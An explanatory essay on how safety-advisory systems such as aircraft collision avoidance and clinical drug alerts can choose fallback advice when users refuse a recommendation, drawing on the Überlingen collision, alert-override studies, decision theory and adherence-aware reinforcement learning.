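# What a safety assistant should do when the user rejects its recommendation

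## What can an assistant do after a user says no?

Many safety systems advise people who remain free to refuse. Collision-avoidance equipment instructs an airline pilot to climb, prescribing software warns a doctor against a drug, and a health assistant recommends that a patient go to hospital. An assistant's primary recommendation is the action it ranks first and proposes first. How it should respond when the user rejects that recommendation is a separate design problem. A design that plans for refusal in advance can be called recovery-oriented, though the term has no settled definition and doesn't name an established school. Most of the evidence comes from aviation and medicine, where machines have advised professionals for decades and investigators have studied what happened next.

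On the night of 1 July 2002, a Bashkirian Airlines Tupolev airliner and a DHL cargo Boeing were on crossing paths at 36,000 feet over southern Germany. Both carried the Traffic Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which tracks nearby aircraft through their transponders. When a collision threatens, TCAS issues a resolution advisory, an instruction to climb, descend or change vertical speed. The controller in Zurich told the Tupolev crew to descend. Seven seconds later, TCAS told them to climb and the Boeing crew to descend. According to the timeline in *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, an accident study by the FAA, the US aviation regulator, the Tupolev's copilot objected that "it says 'climb'", and the commander answered that the controller was guiding them down. The Tupolev crew descended, as did the Boeing crew, who were following their own advisory. The aircraft collided over the town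 of Überlingen 36 seconds after the two advisories, and all 71 people aboard died.

The medical scene is a fictitious teaching case, *Overriding drug alerts results in patient death*, from CRICO, the malpractice insurer of Harvard's hospitals. A 61-year-old woman with a clot in her heart is taking dofetilide, a drug for irregular heartbeat. When her heart begins to race, a cardiology resident orders a second rhythm drug, amiodarone. An alert warns against the combination because both drugs lengthen the QT interval, a phase of the heart's electrical cycle, which can set off a lethal arrhythmia. The resident overrides the alert, then overrides two more for anti-nausea drugs that also lengthen the interval. The patient goes into cardiac arrest and later dies.

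### What counts as a refusal

The resident dismissed the alert and kept the order. This is an override, a refusal that the user enters into the system. The Tupolev crew entered nothing and flew the opposite way. Refusal therefore has to mean any failure to take the recommended action, whether the user says no, overrides the recommendation, doesn't respond, responds too weakly or too late, or does the opposite.

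EUROCONTROL's *TCAS RA not Followed* (2017), a study from the European air traffic organisation, sorts pilots' departures from an advisory in much this way. Of 139 answers from pilots who had not followed one, 64 described no manoeuvre, 49 a vertical rate below the required one, 18 a rate above it, and only 8 a manoeuvre in the opposite direction, as happened at Überlingen. In *What's going on up there?*, Drozdowski and Michalski classified only 38% of advisories as followed, but the share improved markedly by 12 seconds after the advisory, so some apparent refusals were just late responses.

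EUROCONTROL traces each failure to one of four points: the crew did not detect the advisory, misinterpreted it, decided against it, or executed it badly. Only the third is a refusal in the ordinary sense. For design, it is more useful to count all four as refusals, because the danger is the same and the equipment often can't distinguish between them using little more than the flight path.

TCAS version 7.1, an upgrade of the version involved at Überlingen, can change its advisories when one aircraft is not moving as instructed. It issues a reversal, which tells the complying aircraft to move in the opposite vertical direction, and then changes the other aircraft's advisory to match what its crew is already doing. It waits at least ten seconds after the first advisory before doing this, a long time in an encounter that lasts 36 seconds, because an earlier change would not leave the crew time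 to comply.

Software may have to infer a refusal even when the user has given an answer. Slight, Seger and colleagues (2013), in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, studied drug-interaction alerts in primary care practices attached to two Boston hospitals, where prescribers who overrode an alert had to pick a reason from a list. The researchers checked the charts behind 121 overrides with the reason "will monitor as recommended", all of which they considered appropriate, and found the monitoring in 43. In the rest, the prescriber had openly rejected the primary recommendation but had also skipped the monitoring they agreed to instead, which was evident only from a missing laboratory order.

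### The possible responses

A fallback is whatever the assistant recommends after a refusal. A substitute is a fallback that replaces the refused action with another way to reach the same goal. In the resident's case, that would be a different drug for the racing heart. A mitigation is a fallback that accepts the user's choice and makes it less dangerous. Amiodarone would still be given, but with continuous QT monitoring and without the two nausea drugs. An assistant can also respond without recommending anything new, which brings the total to seven possible responses.

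- Repeat or strengthen the advice: TCAS can follow "climb" with "increase climb", which raises the required rate from 1,500 to 2,500 feet per minute.
- Ask for the reason, as the Boston software does with its list.
- Offer a substitute: *Electronic medication alerts reduce inappropriate prescribing of warfarin with interacting drugs* describes alerts that named an alternative to a drug that strengthens the blood thinner warfarin, though the alternative came with the warning and not after a refusal.
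- Offer a mitigation: the Boston software lets a prescriber who overrides an alert order follow-up laboratory tests on the spot.
- Call in another person, for instance a pharmacist who can hold the order.
- Withdraw: once the Boston prescriber has picked a reason, the order goes through.
- Act without the user: the nearest working example is an Airbus function through which the autopilot can fly the advisory, and Airbus presents it as help for crews in complying, not as a way to overrule them.

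Several of these options are weaker than they look. Strengthening the advice assumes the user is already moving in the right direction. The Tupolev's "increase climb" advisory came eight seconds before the impact, when both aircraft were descending at almost the same rate with less than 100 feet between them, according to the BFU, the German accident investigation bureau. Calling for help requires a working phone line. A controller at a neighbouring German centre had an alert about the two aircraft on his display and tried three times to telephone Zurich, but the telephone system there was down for maintenance.

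Asking for the reason takes time, and the answers can be worthless. In two Saudi hospitals, *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* found no reason recorded for 37.7% of overridden alerts, and 68% of the free-text explanations were meaningless characters such as "CCCC". Users may also worry about leaving a record of their disagreement. Clinicians in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of AI support in medical emergencies, wanted to stay free to ignore the AI's advice and worried about the legal consequences of such a record.

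A hard stop is an alert that blocks an order until the user changes it or obtains an exception. It goes further than strengthening the advice but not as far as acting alone, because it removes one option and leaves the user to choose among the others. The Boston software uses hard stops for interactions in its life-threatening category, so the prescriber must discontinue the interacting drug to proceed. AHRQ PSNet's *Unintended effects of a computerized physician order entry nearly hard-stop alert* (2016) describes a randomized trial of a near hard stop for warfarin prescribed with a common antibiotic. As the title suggests, blocking the order caused problems of its own.

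Comparing the responses requires two more terms. The default outcome is what is expected to happen if the user refuses and gets no further help. For the Tupolev it was a collision; for a patient who has taken two interacting drugs together for years, it may be no harm. A fallback is worth offering if it improves on the default outcome, even if it is much worse than the primary recommendation. The safety floor is the level of risk above which the assistant will not recommend an option, whatever the user prefers. The floor limits only the assistant's recommendations, so a health assistant may decline to recommend that a man with chest pain drive himself to hospital, but he remains free to do so.

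### Why people refuse

Many refusals rest on information that the system lacks. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies and found that prescribers' most common reasons included "patients have tolerated before" and an out-of-date medication list. Such claims are often true. Slight and colleagues found the tolerance claim 78 times, and in 63 of those cases the charts showed that the patient had been on the newer drug long enough to support it. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* notes that the claim can still mislead, because an earlier dose with no recorded reaction may have caused a delayed or undocumented one.

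For pilots, the equivalent is seeing the other aircraft, which accounted for 59 of the 131 reasons for not following an advisory in EUROCONTROL's survey, far more than any other. It is a poor reason because a pilot has little chance of confirming in the moment that the aircraft they see is the one that triggered the advisory.

The Tupolev crew had an instruction from the controller that conflicted with the TCAS advisory, and their manual did not settle which to follow. One passage described the controller's instructions as the most important tool and TCAS as an additional instrument. Another, which the BFU report reproduces, prohibited any manoeuvre contrary to an advisory.

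Other users understand the advice but weigh the goals differently. A doctor may judge that a drug's benefit exceeds its risk, and a pilot on final approach may feel pressure to land rather than delay the flight. Some users distrust the system, a reason given explicitly in six of the 131 answers in the pilot survey. Frequent irrelevant warnings add to that distrust in hospitals, where average override rates ranged from 46.2% to 96.2% across the studies in Poly and colleagues' review.

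Some users misread the advice. An older TCAS advisory, "adjust vertical speed, adjust", always called for a lower vertical rate, but the spoken words did not make that clear, and many pilots increased their rate instead. Version 7.1 changed the wording to "level off, level off". Offering a different manoeuvre would not have helped a crew that already meant to comply.

Some users cannot comply. In 20 of the 131 cases the advisory ended before the pilot could respond, and in 14 the ground was too close. Lack of time has a similar effect in a clinic. In *A survey of factors affecting clinician acceptance of clinical decision support* (Sittig, Krall and colleagues, 2006), 80% of the primary care physicians surveyed said they were less likely to accept an alert when behind schedule, and 84% were at least 20 minutes behind at least some of the time.

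A safety assistant should be designed on the assumption that some refusals may be right. EUROCONTROL estimated from pilots' own accounts that about 38% of the refusals in its survey might have been legitimate. Slight and colleagues judged 68.2% of 496 overrides appropriate, in a sample drawn from the prescribers who overrode most often. But a bad refusal can look the same as a good one. CRICO's resident dismissed an alert without having read the chart, and so missed the fact that triggered it. A cardiologist with a sound reason for the same order would have dismissed the same alert.

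### A working system and an unwilling user

Engineers usually use "fallback" to mean a backup for a component that has failed. Microsoft's design guidance uses the word in this sense when an AI system is too uncertain to act and hands over to an older method, a simpler model or a human. *Lost in the Fallback* (2026) deals with a related case, in which models choose among predefined actions and need somewhere to send requests that fit none of them. In both cases, the machine cannot do the job. At Überlingen, TCAS did detect the conflict and issue two compatible resolution advisories (RAs), but one crew did not follow theirs, and the procedures made no allowance for that. The BFU's report, as FlightGlobal quotes it, found that the philosophy of the system "provides only one procedure after the issuance of an RA", which is to follow it.

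A system loses nothing by abandoning a failed component, but a recommendation the user has refused is often still the best action available, and the user may yet take it. However, a refusal from someone with better information is also evidence that the recommendation was wrong. Two warnings from engineering still apply after a refusal. Microsoft lists falling back too late among the common pitfalls, and *Lost in the Fallback* reports models that identify a request correctly but choose the wrong fallback.

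A fallback can keep a user from doing something worse, but it can also give up the best action too early. Suppose TCAS had reversed its advisories at Überlingen after fifteen seconds, telling the Tupolev to keep descending and the Boeing to climb. If the Tupolev's crew had continued to obey the controller and the Boeing's crew had continued to obey TCAS, the aircraft would probably have drawn apart. But the Tupolev's copilot was still pointing to the "climb" advisory five seconds before the impact. If he had persuaded the rest of the crew to climb just as the advisories changed, both aircraft would have been climbing.

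The same conflict plays out more slowly in prescribing. Offering follow-up tests protects the patient if the doctor would have ordered the drug anyway. But if one more warning would have changed the doctor's mind, the offer deprives the patient of the safer drug, and the tests may never happen. The downside of yielding depends on how likely the user is to reconsider, and the benefit depends on how bad the default outcome is. The assistant can only estimate these when the user refuses.

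## How is the fallback chosen?

An assistant can use these estimates in four steps. It revises its confidence in the primary recommendation, drops the options that the user's objection rules out, drops any that are too dangerous to recommend, and chooses among the rest by weighing how good each one is against how likely the user is to accept it. This is ordinary decision theory, but decision-support tools seldom use it. Miller (2023) complained in *Explainable AI Is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* that when a user disagrees with a tool's answer and finds its reasons unconvincing, "the machine offers little else".

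### Updating on the refusal

Suppose an assistant is 90% sure that its advice is right, and the experts who use it refuse right advice 10% of the time and wrong advice 60% of the time. In 1,000 cases the advice is right 900 times, and the experts refuse it in 90 of them. It is wrong 100 times, and they refuse it in 60. Of the 150 refusals, 90 are refusals of right advice, so after a refusal the assistant should be only 60% sure. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability on new evidence, gives the same answer:

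P(right | refused) = (0.9 × 0.1) ÷ (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.6) = 0.09 ÷ 0.15 = 0.6

The size of the drop depends on the ratio between the two refusal rates. Here users refuse wrong advice six times as often as right advice, so a refusal lowers the odds that the advice is right from 9:1 to 3:2. If users refuse half of all advice whatever its quality, a refusal carries no information and the assistant should stay 90% sure. Hospital alerts come close to this when prescribers dismiss nearly all of them. If a doctor overrides 85% of right alerts and 95% of wrong ones, an override should lower the assistant's confidence only to 89%. A refusal can even raise its confidence. If patients tend to refuse frightening advice, and frightening advice is more often right, they might refuse right advice 30% of the time and wrong advice 20%. The assistant should then be 93% sure after a refusal.

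When the same person refuses the same advice again for the same reason, the second refusal adds almost no evidence that the advice is wrong. If the assistant treated it as independent of the first, the original figures would lower its confidence in the advice from 60% to 20%, and it would abandon good advice merely because it had asked twice. A second expert who reaches the same view without hearing the first provides much stronger evidence.

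When researchers check overridden alerts against patients' charts, the share of overrides they judge appropriate roughly indicates how likely a refused alert was to be wrong. The share differs greatly by type of alert. Among the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, Nanji and colleagues judged 92% of overrides of drug-allergy alerts appropriate, but only 12% of overrides of alerts about kidney function. In those practices, an override should leave the system with very little confidence in an allergy warning but only slightly reduce its confidence in a kidney warning. For drug interactions, the share ranged from 0% to 95% across the review, so one hospital can't safely use another's figures. The measure is also imperfect because reviewers accepted some overrides based on a promise to monitor the patient, and in those cases the warning may have been right.

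The same inference underlies the off-switch game, a model of when a machine should let a person switch it off.

### Removing options

In the second step, the assistant removes the refused action and every option that shares the feature the user objected to. A patient who refuses to go to hospital because nobody else can look after her children will also refuse a different hospital, but she might accept a clinic appointment that afternoon. If she refused because the recommended hospital treated her badly last year, another hospital is the obvious fallback.

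Some of the override reasons in Poly and colleagues' review help determine the fallback. "No reasonable alternative" rules out every substitute and leaves only mitigations. A prescriber who replies that the patient will take the combination only briefly has more or less proposed a mitigation, and the assistant could offer to put a stop date on the order. A prescriber who says the computer misread the prescription is objecting to the advice itself. That objection belongs in the first step, and the assistant should recalculate before it suggests anything.

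If the user gives no reason, as often happens, the assistant should remove only the refused action from its options and lower its estimate of how likely the user is to accept similar ones. Suppose that, among patients who refuse to go to a recommended hospital without saying why, half object to hospitals in general and half object only to that hospital. If 80% of the second group and none of the first would accept a different hospital, the acceptance rate for that fallback is 40%.

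The list of candidates should also include whatever the user wants to do instead. Miller proposes tools that make no recommendation and present evidence for and against the options the user names. He limits the proposal to medium- and high-stakes decisions that come up rarely and leave time to think, which excludes collision warnings. But an assistant that makes recommendations can still use the idea after a refusal, by taking the user's plan as given and looking for ways to make it safer.

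The third step applies the safety floor. The assistant must do this before it weighs value against acceptance, or it could choose a dangerous option simply because nearly everyone would agree to it.

### Weighing value against acceptance

For each option that remains, the assistant calculates a score:

P(accept) × U(option) + (1 − P(accept)) × U(default outcome)

P(accept) is the probability that the user takes the option, and U is its utility, a measure of how good the outcome is. Suppose the refused recommendation had a utility of 100 and three options remain, B, C and D. B is nearly as good as the refused recommendation but so similar to it that the user will probably refuse it too. C is a reasonable compromise, and D is a modest precaution that almost anyone would accept.

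| Option | Value | Acceptance | Score if the default outcome is worth 20 | Score if it is worth −100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 95 | 10% | 27.5 | −80.5 |
| C | 80 | 70% | 62 | 26 |
| D | 60 | 95% | 58 | 52 |

C wins when the default outcome is tolerable and D wins when it is terrible. Rewriting the formula shows why:

U(default outcome) + P(accept) × [U(option) − U(default outcome)]

The first term is the same for every option, so the ranking depends on acceptance multiplied by the improvement over the default. When the default is worth 20, C improves on it by 60 and D by only 40, a big enough gap to make up for C's lower acceptance. When the default is worth −100, the improvements are 180 and 160. Acceptance matters more as the default gets worse, because either option would avert most of the harm if the user took it.

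The switch from C to D happens when the default is worth 4. B wins only if the default is worth more than 77.5, because a refusal then does so little harm that the assistant can risk proposing an option the user will probably reject. The safety floor rules out options that score well on average but carry too great a risk of disaster. Without it, a fifth option with an average value of 65 and an acceptance rate of 99% would score 64.6 against the milder default and beat all three, even if it carried a one-in-fifty chance of death.

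The first step affects the fourth because the default outcome depends on whether the original advice was right. Suppose refusing leads to an outcome worth −20 if the advice was right and 50 if it was wrong. An assistant that is still 90% sure of its advice expects −13 and offers D, while one that has lowered its confidence to 60% expects 8 and offers C. For simplicity, the example holds the values of C and D fixed, although a refusal may change those too.

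The formula also assumes a single offer, which may be all there is time for in a cockpit. If the user will listen to another suggestion after refusing, the value of making that suggestion should replace the default outcome in the formula. With the milder default, offering C and then D scores 73.4, and offering B, C and D in turn scores 75.6, more than any single offer. This favors starting at the top and working down if refusals do no harm. But if hearing B first made the user a tenth less likely to accept each of the others, the longer sequence would score 72.9, less than the 73.4 for C and then D, and the assistant would do better to skip B.

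Adherence-aware optimisation applies similar weights to the first recommendation, before anyone has refused anything.

### Why the runner-up can be the wrong fallback

The simplest design picks the next option in the original ranking. In the example this is B, which scores lowest against both defaults. Apart from whether the user would accept it, the runner-up often depends on the same assumption as the primary recommendation, so a refusal that casts doubt on that assumption undermines both. If a doctor rejects a dose reduction because the kidney test behind it is out of date, a slightly smaller reduction based on the same test has the same problem.

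The original ranking also scored each action as part of a plan, and after the refusal that plan may no longer work. Economists call the general form of this problem the theory of the second best. In 1956 Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed that when an economy's best outcome requires several conditions and one of them cannot hold, the best achievable outcome may require departing from the others as well. A common example is a monopoly that pollutes. A monopolist produces less than a competitive industry would, which normally hurts everyone else. But if nothing can be done about the pollution, breaking up the monopoly would increase both output and pollution, and could leave the public worse off.

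The TCAS plan at Überlingen failed in this way, because descending was right for the Boeing only if the Tupolev climbed. A medical plan can fail in the same way. An assistant might tell a man with severe abdominal pain to go to hospital and to eat or drink nothing on the way, in case he needs surgery. If he insists on staying at home, he no longer has that reason to fast and may be better off drinking fluids.

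Lipsey and Lancaster's result is a reason for the assistant to recalculate the whole plan, treating the refusal as fixed. The result does not establish that the other conditions should always change, or in which direction, so the assistant has no reason to assume that the opposite of its original advice is now correct.

### Advice that applies only after a refusal

If the assistant suggests a mitigation, such as telling the resident to monitor the patient's heart continuously while she receives amiodarone, it may appear to have recommended amiodarone. Philosophers have studied such instructions in deontic logic, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) describes as the branch of symbolic logic concerned with notions such as permissible, obligatory and optional. The instruction "Do A; if you will not do A, do B" includes a contrary-to-duty obligation, which comes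 into force only when someone has violated another obligation.

Such instructions are hard to write in logic, even though they are easy to follow in English. Roderick Chisholm gave the best-known example in 1963: (1) Jones ought to go and help his neighbours; (2) it ought to be that if he goes, he tells them he is coming; (3) if he does not go, he ought not to tell them he is coming; (4) he does not go. These sentences are consistent in English, but in standard deontic logic (1) and (2) imply that Jones ought to tell his neighbours he is coming, while (3) and (4) imply that he ought not to. Writing the conditionals differently can avoid the contradiction, but then one of the sentences follows from another, although in English each adds something new.

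James Forrester's 1984 paradox of the gentle murderer is closer to the resident's case. Smith ought not to murder Jones, but if he does, he ought to do it gently. Smith does murder him, so it seems to follow that he ought to murder him gently. In standard deontic logic, if something ought to happen, so should whatever it entails. Murdering gently entails murdering, so Smith ought to murder Jones. By the same reasoning, advice to give amiodarone with monitoring would become advice to give amiodarone.

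The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* sorts the proposed solutions into five groups, including some that change the logic of "if" and some that bring in time. One widely used approach makes obligation relative to circumstances. "Do A" describes the best of all the available situations. "If not A, do B" describes the best of the situations in which A does not happen. Both can be true, and the second does not imply that the user was right to refuse A. On this reading, the assistant recommends the monitoring and not the drug. The safety floor should therefore allow the recommendation even though amiodarone with monitoring may still carry more risk than the floor allows, because the resident chose the drug and monitoring makes it less dangerous.

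The approach works only if the condition stays attached to the advice. "The recommendation is still a different drug; if you give this one, monitor the heart continuously" keeps the condition, while a log entry that reads "recommended: amiodarone with monitoring" loses it. Solutions that bring in time also suggest that the primary recommendation stands, and the assistant should keep it in view, until the patient has had the drug. After that, only the monitoring advice is useful. A hurried doctor may still miss the "if", and a pilot with seconds to respond needs one instruction without conditions.

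### Offering several good options from the start

An assistant can avoid some refusals by offering more than one option. If three treatments are about equally good and it recommends only one, a doctor who prefers another has to reject its advice. Reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm learns from rewards which actions pay off over a series of decisions, normally produces a policy that gives a single action for each state the patient might be in. A set-valued policy gives several and lets the user choose. Milani Fard and Pineau (2014) introduced the idea in *Non-Deterministic Policies in Markovian Decision Processes*, work that first appeared in 2011. They argued that doctors were unlikely to accept systems that recommended only one action, because these left so little room for their own judgement.

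Formally, the policy Π assigns to each state s a non-empty set Π(s) of the actions available there. Because the user may pick any of them, Milani Fard and Pineau value each action on the assumption that the user will make the worst permitted choice at every later step:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ × Σ T(s, a, s′) × min Q(s′, a′)

R(s, a) is the expected immediate reward for taking action a in state s. T(s, a, s′) is the probability that the action leads to state s′, the sum is over all such states, and γ discounts later rewards. The minimum is over the actions a′ in Π(s′). The value of a state, V(s), is the lowest Q among the actions in Π(s). The policy is ε-optimal if V(s) ≥ (1 − ε) × V*(s) in every state, where V* is the value under the best possible choices. With ε at 0.05, a user who always picks the worst action in the set still gets at least 95% of the best expected result.

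Their search algorithm looks for the largest policy that meets this condition. It starts with a small policy that certainly qualifies, adds one action in one state, and recalculates the worst case. If the policy still meets the condition, the algorithm adds another action, and if not, it abandons that branch, because adding actions can never improve the worst case. They tested it on data from a trial of more than 4,000 patients with depression, with 19 treatments and a reward for remission. For patients with the mildest symptoms at the second stage of treatment, a margin of zero allowed only cognitive therapy. A margin of 1.5% added the antidepressant sertraline, and a margin of 2% gave four options.

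They also tested the idea on people, in a game where players clicked through Wikipedia to find as many pages as possible containing a target word. Some players saw highlighted words from a set-valued policy with a margin of 10%, and others had no help. With the target "marriage", players with hints found 2.63 pages on average, players without them 1.94, and the computer alone 1.88. Hints also helped with "military" and "book". With "animal", where the computer alone did much worse than people, hints made no statistically significant difference. Three other target words had too few players to analyse.

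Tang, Modi and colleagues (2020), in *Clinician-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, extended the method to problems in which nobody has a model of how patients respond and the algorithm must learn from records. An obvious shortcut is to find the best policy and then list every action whose value comes within 5% of the best. But those values assume perfect choices from then on. If the user gives up 5% at each of four decisions, only about 81% of the value is left. Tang and colleagues therefore judge each action by what follows if later choices also come from the list:

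π(s) = {a : Q^π(s, a) ≥ (1 − ζ) × V*(s)}

Here π is the set-valued policy and ζ (zeta) is the permitted loss, like ε above. The definition is circular because the list depends on values that depend on the list, so the algorithm improves both together. It first estimates V* by ordinary reinforcement learning. Then it works through recorded steps, each with a state, an action, a reward and the next state. At each step, it uses its current estimates to make a provisional list for the next state, then moves the recorded action's value towards the reward plus the discounted value of the worst action on that list. If the list is empty, it uses the best available action instead. Tang and colleagues proved that this settles on a unique answer when rewards are never negative and the process never returns to an earlier state. The proof does not cover real patients, who can return to earlier states.

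The clinical test used the records of 20,940 intensive-care patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Every four hours, the policy chose among 25 combinations of intravenous fluid and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. Survival scored 100 points and death in hospital scored −100. With a margin of 5%, half of the states had more than one acceptable action. Tang and colleagues used two methods to estimate the policy's value from the records and got 84.3 and 89.7. A policy that named only the best action scored 91.6 and 92.2, and the patients' actual treatment scored 73.1. Allowing more than one acceptable action lowered the estimated value by about 8% by one method and 3% by the other. No clinician used the lists of acceptable actions to treat patients.

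In the sepsis results, sicker patients had fewer near-equivalent options on average, so there were fewest fallbacks to choose from when a refusal would be most dangerous. For some patients, the policy rated very high doses of both drugs as roughly equivalent to doing nothing. Tang and colleagues suggest that these patients were so ill that the outcome was similar either way. The two options may score equally on survival, but a doctor would not regard one as a substitute for the other.

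A set-valued policy also cannot replace a fallback. In the earlier example, a policy with a margin of 5% would list the primary recommendation and B, which users nearly always refuse, but leave out C and D, the two that won. The worst-case guarantee covers a user who picks the worst option on the list, but not one who rejects the whole list.

Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, closed this gap by removing the freedom to refuse. In their study, 1,600 people played a game in which they chose which burning patch of forest to put out next. An AI rated the patches, and players could click only on those rated close to the best. At the best setting, players with this help scored about 30% higher than players without it and about 2% higher than the AI alone, so the players evidently contributed something. But the result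 comes from one toy game, and players could not choose a patch outside the AI's list, which makes the method closer to a hard stop than to advice.

*Set-Valued Policy Learning* (Fuentes-Vicente, Even and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different reason for listing several treatments, which is that the data may be too thin to show which is best. Milani Fard and Pineau had left that problem for later work. One of the new methods calculates a range of plausible outcomes for each treatment and finds the treatment with the highest lower limit. It keeps that treatment and every other one whose upper limit is at least as high as that lower limit. In simulated data where two treatments were equally good for some patients, one version of the method listed exactly those two for 81% of such patients. Another version, which estimated the ranges differently, did so for only 31% and produced longer lists.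 The researchers also tested methods on 32,480 accident records, where the decision was whether to give a massive blood transfusion. The method they selected left the decision open for 15% of test patients, and all the methods they compared performed about as well as the clinicians had.

### What is hard to estimate

The first difficulty is predicting which treatment a clinician would pick from a list. Fuentes-Vicente and colleagues had no record of clinicians choosing from one, so they used two assumptions. One is that clinicians choose at random, which gives a cautious estimate as long as real clinicians do better than chance. The other is that they choose among the listed treatments in the same proportions as in the past. If clinicians gave three doses to 60%, 30% and 10% of similar patients and the list contains only the second and third, this method predicts that they will pick the second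 75% of the time and the third 25%.

An assistant could use the same calculation after a user refuses the first dose, but it would treat that user as an average clinician who had lost an option. The 25% acceptance rate for a stronger dose would not apply to someone who refused the first because it was too strong. Small errors can also matter, because with a default outcome worth 20, C is the right fallback only if its acceptance rate is above about 63%, and the estimate in the example was 70%.

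The default outcome is even harder to determine, because few people have measured what happens after a refusal. Only 5 of the 23 studies in Poly and colleagues' review looked at whether patients were harmed by their drugs. The most direct approach is to ask users what they intend to do, ideally before they see the recommendation. Miller describes experiments in which Buçinca and colleagues tested techniques of this kind, such as making people commit to a decision first. The techniques slightly reduced people's tendency to accept wrong advice, but participants liked them less than the alternatives. Users also do not always do what they say they intend to do, as the missing laboratory orders in Boston showed.

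The assistant seldom needs an exact figure. In the example, it only needs to know whether the default outcome is worth more or less than 4. If every plausible estimate is well below 4, D is the right fallback.

The reason for the refusal affects both of these estimates. If the system has no usable record of the reason, the assistant can estimate whether asking for it is worth the time. Suppose 70% of users would always accept C and the other 30% never would, and the default outcome scores −100. If the assistant cannot tell the two groups apart, it should offer everyone D, for a score of 52. If one question told them apart, it could offer C to the first group and D to the second, for a score of 71.6. Asking would then raise the score by nearly 20 points, minus any loss from the delay. If the same fallback is best for every likely reason, the assistant should offer it without asking.

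## Should the first recommendation already allow for refusal?

An assistant that expects refusals can plan for them by changing what it recommends first. Doctors do this when they prescribe a once-daily pill to a patient who would forget half the doses of a slightly better drug. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022), in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, worked out when such a change is worthwhile. They found that following only part of a better plan can leave the user worse off than getting no advice.

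### The adherence-aware model

They describe the user's situation as a Markov decision process, the kind of model that Milani Fard and Pineau used for set-valued policies. Each action earns a reward and leads to a next state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. A policy's return is the average total reward, with later rewards counting for less. At a discount factor λ of 0.5, each step of delay halves a reward's value.

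The usual method finds the policy with the highest return and recommends it, as though the user will carry out every step. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet assume that the user ends up with a mixture:

π_eff = θ × π_alg + (1 − θ) × π_base

The baseline policy, π_base, is what the user does without advice, such as a hospital's current standard of care. The algorithm recommends a policy, π_alg. At each step, the user takes the recommended action with probability θ (theta), called the adherence level, and otherwise takes the baseline action. The resulting behavior is the effective policy, π_eff. The assistant's task is to find the π_alg that gives π_eff the highest return.

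Computing the best advice when the user may refuse is about as easy as solving the ordinary problem. The algorithm treats each action as having its own consequences with probability θ and the consequences of the user's habit otherwise. The best policy under these altered consequences is the best advice to give.

### A better plan that does worse

In Grand-Clément and Pauphilet's example, the user starts in State 1 and can go to State 2 or State 3. From either, the next step leads to State 4, which gives a reward of 1 in every period from then on, or to State 5, which gives no reward. State 2 also gives a reward of 0.1. The discount factor is 0.5.

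The user's habit is to go through State 3 to State 4, for a return of 0.5. The algorithm's plan goes through State 2 to State 4 and collects the extra reward, for a return of 0.55. But in State 2, the user's habit is to go on to State 5. This does no harm until somebody sends the user to State 2, which might represent a new treatment that a doctor isn't used to prescribing. The algorithm's plan also wrongly recommends State 5 from State 3. An algorithm that assumes full adherence can make this mistake because a user who always follows the plan never reaches State 3, so the recommendation there doesn't affect the expected return.

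If the user follows the plan half the time, four routes are equally likely.

| First step | Second step | Route | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows | Follows | 1 → 2 → 4 | 0.55 |
| Follows | Refuses | 1 → 2 → 5 | 0.05 |
| Refuses | Refuses | 1 → 3 → 4 | 0.50 |
| Refuses | Follows | 1 → 3 → 5 | 0 |

The average is 0.275, little more than half of what the user would get without an assistant. Correcting the advice in State 3 raises it to 0.40, which is still worse than the habit. The corrected plan is worth recommending only if adherence is above 90%, and the original plan only above 95%. The corrected plan's threshold is 90% because entering State 2 earns 0.1 at once but risks later rewards worth 1 at that point. A user with a 10% chance of going wrong there loses on average exactly what they gained.

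With the original plan, more adherence can do harm. The return falls as adherence rises from zero to 47.5%, then starts to recover. A campaign that raised adherence from 10% to 40% would lower the return from 0.415 to 0.28. Such adherence levels are realistic in medicine. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet cite the World Health Organization's observation that long-term adherence to treatment for chronic illness is as low as 50%.

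The damage comes from users who abandon the plan partway. If each user decides once whether to follow the whole plan or none of it, half of them get 0.55 and half get 0.5, and the better plan is the right advice at any adherence level. But a patient who starts a new drug and skips the blood tests, for example, may end up worse off than if they had declined the drug.

### When refusal changes the best advice

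Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that, at any adherence level between zero and 100%, there are decision problems in which ignoring refusal causes an arbitrarily large loss. Raising the discount factor in the example to 0.99 shows how the loss can grow. The habit then returns about 98. The original plan returns only 0.1 more when always followed, but about 80 at 90% adherence. Even the corrected plan is worth recommending only when adherence is above about 99.9%.

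Their other results are more reassuring. The best recommendation changes only at certain values of θ, so a rough estimate of adherence is often enough. The ordinary best plan is always the right advice when adherence is close to full. If the user's habit is the best advice at one adherence level, it is also the best at every lower level. An assistant that adjusts its advice to the user's adherence never does worse than the habit, and its return never falls as adherence rises.

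Refusal also doesn't change the best recommendation when today's action doesn't affect tomorrow's situation, as when a doctor treats a series of unrelated patients. Refusals lower the return, but the assistant should still recommend the best action. This assumes that the user is equally likely to follow any recommendation. If the user is more likely to accept some options than others, the assistant has to weigh each option's value against its chance of acceptance, even for a single decision, just as it does when choosing a fallback.

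Partial adherence can also help. Suppose State 5 gives a reward of 2 in every period instead of 0. The user's habit is now right in State 2 and the algorithm's plan is right in State 3, but following either one alone never leads to the state where it is right. A user who follows the plan half the time gets a return of 0.775, more than from either the habit or the plan alone. Partial adherence can beat both policies only when neither is optimal.

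Grand-Clément and Pauphilet ran two simulations to see how much refusal matters in less contrived problems. In the first, a machine wears out through eight conditions, and the best policy for a user who always follows the advice is to repair it from the fifth condition onwards. If the user makes no repairs when rejecting the advice, this policy remains the best advice down to 88% adherence. Below that, an assistant that doesn't allow for refusal loses up to 13.34% of the return it could have had. If the user would repair the machine anyway once it has broken down, the loss never exceeds about 4%.

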